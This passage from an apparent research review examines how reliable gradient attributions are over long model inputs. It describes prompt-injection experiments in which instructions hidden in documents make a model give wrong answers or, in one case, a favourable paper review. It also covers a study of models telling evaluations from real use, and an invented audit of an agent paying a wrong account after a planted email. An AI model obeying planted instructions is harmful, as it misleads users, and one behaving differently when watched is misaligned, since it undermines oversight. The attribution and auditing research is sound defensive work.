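| Best method other than HETA | 2.05 | 2.15 | 1.55 | 2.05 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

HETA's Soft-NS scores were 2.31 to 2.60, and no other method exceeded 0.61. Soft-NS favours HETA because it perturbs tokens and HETA has a masking component. It also favours methods that give high scores to most tokens, even if their ranking is poor, because more of the text is left intact and the output changes less. A fair comparison would require each method to preserve the same total amount of text.

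There are also errors in the reported results. For four of the competing methods, all six scores for Phi-3 Medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, match those for Qwen2.5 3B to two decimal places. Two different models would almost never agree on 24 numbers, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake. On a separate test with planted evidence, HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. The score is defined as the attribution on relevant text minus the attribution on irrelevant text, after scaling the total to 1, so it should never exceed 1. These problems make the size of HETA's lead unreliable and cast doubt on the low scores for integrated gradients.

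### How long the inputs were

The inputs in these comparisons are far shorter than the contexts that current models accept:

| Study | Length of the tested inputs |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, retrieval and variable tracking | 1,024 tokens |
| Pan and colleagues, additional HotpotQA test | 2,048 and 4,096 tokens |
| Liang and colleagues | the examples released by Pan and colleagues |
| Liu and colleagues | story excerpts of at least 50 words; single translation examples |
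| Pramanik and colleagues | 512 tokens, or 2,048 in overlapping windows |

Pan and colleagues describe building retrieval tasks of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, but the results in their main table all use 1,024. That table varies the number of keys and steps but not the length, so it doesn't support the claim that other methods get worse as the context grows. HETA's default version estimates second derivatives within windows of 512 tokens, so even in longer runs, that part of the score never links tokens further apart than this.

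The additional HotpotQA test is the only one here that reports accuracy at several lengths. The 1,024-token results include only questions that the model answered correctly, while the results at longer lengths include all questions.

| RISE on HotpotQA | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.155 | 0.383 | 0.232 |
| IFR | 0.074 | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| FlashTrace | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.025 |

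Pan and colleagues take the last column as a sign that FlashTrace remains reliable over long inputs, but all three methods improved between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and the test gets easier as the text grows. Each step masks 5 per cent of the input, which is about 51 tokens at the shortest length and 205 at the longest. If the supporting facts take up 200 tokens, a perfect ranking needs four steps to mask them in the short text and only one in the long text, so the area under the curve can fall even if the method ranks the evidence no better. Masking a fixed number of tokens per step would avoid this.

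None of these four studies varies the distance to the evidence while measuring how much the backward signal grows or shrinks. Some experiments in earlier sections come closer. Ismail and colleagues moved the evidence within 100-step sequences, Wang and colleagues plotted Mamba's gradients against distance, and Zhao and colleagues compared gradients with measured effects in reasoning chains of up to 512 tokens. No experiment does all three, so the central claim that growth in the backward signal makes gradient attributions unreliable over long contexts has been tested only indirectly in language models.

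To test this directly, researchers could place the same fact at distances of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens in otherwise similar text. At each distance, they would record the size of the backward signal, replace the fact with an alternative, and compare the actual change in the output with the change the gradient predicts. If the prediction error rose with the size of the signal, that would support the claim. If the error rose with distance while the signal stayed the same size, the cause would have to be something else, such as saturated attention.

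## Checking gradient attributions in an audit

An auditor has to find out how far back gradient scores stay reliable for the specific model and text. Otherwise, the auditor may rule out a distant passage that affected the output or attribute the output to one that didn't affect it. Which error is more likely depends on the model and the backward signal.

| What happened in the model | Backward signal | Likelier error |
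|---|---|---|
| An LSTM or similar network stored a decision and held it | Almost zero | Clearing the passage behind the decision |
| A transformer head used the passage to choose where to attend | Small, because attention is saturated | Clearing headings, definitions or the words of a question |
| The passage changed a word that the model wrote and then read back | Zero through the written word | Clearing the passage |
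| A network with a positive Lyapunov exponent amplified a tiny difference | Grows with distance, though the output is bounded | Blaming the passage |
| Two passages nearly cancelled in an amplifying memory | Large, with opposite signs | Blaming both |
| Many heads attended to an opening marker, or a new document began | A spike at that position | Blaming the marker or the boundary |

In a Mamba or Gated DeltaNet layer with fixed gates, neither error occurs along the direct route, because the gradient and the real effect shrink together.

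Wrongly high scores are easier to catch than wrongly low ones. Auditors recheck only the passages with high scores, and replacing such a passage once usually shows whether it affected the output. Checks should therefore concentrate on the passages with low scores, which are numerous in a long text.

### Tracing injected text

Prompt injection is a useful test because researchers know which text was responsible. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, the model obeys it, and an investigator has to find it afterwards. To test TracLLM, Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction at five random places in each document, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. They cut the documents into 100-word passages, and each method picked the five passages that seemed to contribute most to the answer from Llama 3.1 8B. In a second test, a retrieval system supplied 50 short texts, usually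 including five with false information.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran a new method, AttnTrace, on the same tests. It scores a passage by the attention it receives from the response, counting only the five tokens in the passage that receive the most. It averages these scores over 30 random subsets, each containing 40 per cent of the passages. The subsets help when an instruction appears several times, because copies in the same text split the attention, so each one scores lower.

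In the table, precision is the share of the five chosen passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that a method found. The injection columns show results for MuSiQue, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Precision and recall were equal for the false texts in HotpotQA.

| Method | Injection: precision | Injection: recall | Injection: seconds | False texts: precision | False texts: seconds |
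|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| One passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

On the injected instructions, the gradient method did about as well as guessing. TracLLM's precision and recall imply about six malicious passages per document (some copies straddle two passages), and a document of 11,000 words has about 112 passages, so guessing would give a precision of about 0.05. For the false texts, guessing would give about 0.10. The gradient method did clearly better than that on HotpotQA but scored only 0.11 and 0.13 on two other datasets.

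Gradients did badly on these long inputs, but neither study shows that distance was the cause. Both attribute the result to noisy gradients without measuring the noise or the size of the backward signal. Their gradient score sums the gradient norms of a passage's tokens, so it measures local sensitivity. Neither study tried integrated gradients. Leave-one-out, which uses no gradients, also did badly, because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others. Repeated copies can also flatten gradients, as the attention self-repair experiments found. Running the same test with a single copy at different depths would help separate these causes.

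Giving the model one passage at a time found the injected instructions as well as TracLLM did, because any single copy of the instructions was enough to produce the wrong answer. TracLLM's search is meant for harder cases, such as two malicious texts that work only together. In that case, TracLLM and AttnTrace both found 98 per cent of the injected passages, but TracLLM took 389 seconds and AttnTrace took 21.

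For an audit, the most useful part of the AttnTrace experiments is a removal test. Wang and colleagues injected an instruction three times, deleted the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, and let the model answer again. The deletion cut the attack's success rate from 77 per cent to 1 per cent. They also traced answers from GPT-5, whose attention weights are not public, by using the attention weights of Llama 3.1 8B as it read the same text and response. Deleting the passages identified this way cut the attack's success rate from 60 per cent to zero, although Llama's attention is not evidence of what GPT-5 used. In a single case study, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to find an instruction, hidden in an 18,350-word research paper, that had led GPT-4o-mini to write a favourable review.

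The same experiments suggest that narrowing the search can lead to missed attacks. DataSentinel, a detector of injected instructions, raised a false alarm on every clean long document. When it received only AttnTrace's top three passages, it raised false alarms on 6 per cent of clean documents, but it missed up to 21 per cent of attacks, depending on their type. Some of those misses may be detector errors, but others could have occurred because AttnTrace left the injected passage out of its top three.

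### Gradients on agent transcripts

Gradients did much better in a study of agents, which are language models that act through tools such as booking systems. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) starts from a specific question, such as which earlier step supplied a reservation number. A small open model reads the transcript and chooses between the action the agent took and an alternative without the detail in question. The gradient of that choice gives each token a score, which the method raises if the token's embedding resembles the words of the question. The method ranked the correct step among its top three in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 51 to 62 per cent for leave-one-out and ContextCite. It needed two forward passes and one backward pass, while the others needed 41 to 64 forward passes.

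The comparison is uneven because only the gradient method was given the question. Without the question, summed gradients ranked the correct step about as well as leave-one-out in two of the three small models and clearly worse in the third. Choosing a more specific output to differentiate gave the most consistent gains, and auditors can do the same.

The labels in this benchmark mark the visible evidence for an action, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from what caused the action inside the acting model. Some small models were better at finding the labelled steps than the model that had taken the action. That would be odd if the labels recorded what the acting model used, so the results are weak evidence about whether the gradients were faithful to that model.

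Attribution methods that use no backward signal can also become less accurate with distance. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help label the main cause of an agent's behaviour in 1,351 transcripts. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 85 per cent of cases when it was the step just before the action, but in only 37 per cent when it was further back. Longer histories contain more candidates, and later steps may repeat information from the step that caused the action. A drop in gradient accuracy with distance is therefore not necessarily due to the backward signal.

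Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to explain failures of Qwen3-4B on agent tasks with inputs averaging 12,374 tokens. They attributed the logit difference between a wrong token and an alternative that would have let the model recover. Only 17 per cent of 300 failures yielded a usable pair of tokens, so the method could not explain most of them.

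Tan and colleagues' most common diagnosis across four benchmarks was that the model had given too little weight to relevant tokens. Over a long input, this diagnosis is vulnerable to the clearing error, because a low score for an instruction could mean that the model ignored it or that the score failed to capture its influence. They also found that masking about two top-ranked tokens was enough, on average, to change the prediction. This supports the high scores, but it doesn't test whether tokens with low scores had little influence.

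Memory is a practical obstacle to computing gradient attributions over long contexts. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to find the sentences behind an agent's action, and the gradient method ran out of memory on the longer transcripts. The paper used only eight transcripts, all built for the study, and reported the gradient method's results only for those it completed.

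AI developers use interpretability tools in their own assessments. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic names activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating behaviour. These tools mainly concern a model's internal vectors and how they affect one another. A brief web search found no 2026 system card that reports input attribution on a long transcript, but it did not cover evaluators' reports and was too limited to rule out such work.

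### Checks for a published conclusion

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* uses integrated gradients to compare how Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium classified 300 prompts as coming from an evaluation or from real use. It attributes the logit difference between the two answers to the input tokens, using a zero baseline and 50 steps. The top 5 per cent of tokens carried about 70 per cent of the attribution signal in Mini and 45 per cent in Medium. The paper concludes that the smaller model matches surface patterns and the larger one uses more of the context. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this, since formatting and artificial-looking details made up 90 per cent of Mini's reasons and 60 per cent of Medium's.

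Because the prompts were short, the main concern is the 50 steps rather than distance. A single point on a steep stretch of the path could give a few tokens enormous scores in one model but not the other, which would look exactly like heavy reliance on those tokens.

To rule this out, the researchers would need to run a completeness check that includes the scores for the instructions, repeat the run with more steps, and confirm that the concentration persists with a different baseline. The paper reports none of these checks.

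To conclude that a model relied on the top-scoring tokens, the researchers would also need to replace those tokens while keeping the prompt's meaning, and compare the effect with that of replacing other tokens. The study did edit prompts in ways that changed the classification, but it rewrote whole prompts, so the edits don't isolate the top-scoring tokens. Two models from one family are also weak evidence for a trend with model size.

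### Working through one transcript

The experiments described so far suggest a set of checks for long inputs, but these are not an established standard. The following example and all its results are invented.

A purchasing agent pays an invoice to an account ending in 41, but the supplier's account on file ends in 07. The transcript is 100,000 tokens long, and the agent does not write the number ending in 41 anywhere in it before the payment. An auditor with access to the model's weights wants to know whether an email 88,000 tokens before the payment affected the choice of account. The auditor divides the transcript into 128 blocks, and the email is in block 15.

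The auditor first defines the output as the log-probability of "41" minus that of "07" at the point where the agent wrote the number. This difference is 4.0. The auditor wants to know the finite effect on this stored action, and keeps the system instructions, which contain the account on file, and all special markers unchanged throughout. Five reruns with different batch sizes vary by 0.1. Tan and colleagues note that switching numerical formats can shift logit differences by about 0.5, so the auditor uses the same format for every run.

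Next, the auditor computes the gradient norms with one forward and one backward pass, averages them within each block, and plots the averages against distance. In this example, the typical norm falls by a factor of 1,000 from the end of the transcript to the beginning. Block 15's average is in the bottom half, and there is a spike at block 60, an unrelated newsletter. So far the auditor can conclude only that the output is insensitive to tiny changes in block 15 and sensitive to tiny changes in block 60. If some norms were exactly zero, rounding might be the reason.

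The auditor then tests the linear range on eight blocks. For each block, the program moves the embeddings 1, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of the way towards neutral text of the same length.

| Distance moved | Block 15: predicted change | Block 15: actual change | Block 60: predicted change | Block 60: actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0003 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 10% | −0.003 | −0.1 | −3 | −0.9 |
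| 30% | −0.01 | −1.2 | −9 | +0.4 |
| 100% | −0.03 | −2.6 | −30 | −0.2 |

Only the last row involves real text, so the auditor uses that row to answer the question. Replacing irrelevant blocks typically shifts the output by up to 0.3 in either direction. Block 15 therefore had a real effect that the gradient did not predict, and block 60 had no detectable effect despite its huge gradient. If the predictions had matched the actual changes for all eight blocks, the auditor would have some reason to trust the gradient for other blocks at similar distances.

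An audit that reports integrated gradients needs a completeness check. With neutral text in all 128 blocks, the output is −6.0, so the scores should add up to 10.0, the difference between this and the original output. They add up to 16.8 with 50 points on the path and 10.3 with 100. Nearly all of the change comes from block 60, whose score drops from 7.2 to 0.6. Block 15's score barely changes, from 1.3 to 1.4, and blocks 31 and 77, whose gradients were tiny, score about 3.5 each both times. The auditor should discard the 50-point scores and treat block 60's score as unsettled until a finer grid confirms it. The scores that stayed steady can be used as shares of the difference from this particular neutral transcript.

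The most important check covers the 64 blocks with the lowest gradient scores. The auditor first replaces each block alone, and only block 15 changes the output by more than 0.3. The auditor then restores block 15 and replaces the other 63 together. The output falls by 8.8, so important evidence must appear in more than one of those 63 blocks.

To find which of the 63 replaced blocks matter, the auditor divides them into eight groups and restores one group at a time while the others stay replaced. Restoring either of two groups brings the output most of the way back. Restoring the blocks in those two groups one by one identifies blocks 31 and 77, which both give the new account number. Either copy is enough, so removing only one had no visible effect. If replacing all 63 blocks together had made no difference, the auditor could have ruled them out for this output and this choice of neutral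 text, but a single low score never justifies that conclusion.

Finally, the auditor calibrates the gradient with planted evidence. In copies of the transcript with neutral text in blocks 15, 31 and 77, the auditor plants a sentence that gives an account number, using ten versions at each of four distances. Running each copy with and without the sentence confirms that the model uses it. The gradient then ranks the planted block among the top 13 of 128 this often:

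| Distance from the payment | Planted block in the top 13 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 10 of 10 |
| 10,000 tokens | 8 of 10 |
| 45,000 tokens | 3 of 10 |
| 88,000 tokens | 1 of 10 |

A random ranking would succeed about once in ten tries, so a low gradient rank at 88,000 tokens is no reason to clear a passage. But with only ten trials, the true detection rate at that distance could be as high as 45 per cent.

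| Check | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five reruns of the original | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient plot | 1 | 1 |
| Eight blocks at four sizes | 32 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 and 100 points, and the neutral transcript | 151 | 150 |
| 64 single replacements, one joint replacement and 24 restorations | 89 | 0 |
| 40 planted sentences, with and without | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 358 | 191 |

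Gradients save no compute on a single transcript cut into coarse blocks, because replacing all 128 blocks one at a time takes only 128 forward passes. They are worth using when the auditor needs scores for individual tokens, or has many similar transcripts from one model and can reuse the calibration. Leaving out integrated gradients removes most of the backward passes.

All these results concern the stored payment. Even if an auditor regenerated the final step many times without the email, everything the agent did in the 88,000 tokens after reading it would stay fixed. For example, the agent may have looked up the supplier because of the email, and the search results would still be in the transcript. To remove that influence, the auditor would have to rerun the agent from block 15 onwards, with working copies of its tools.
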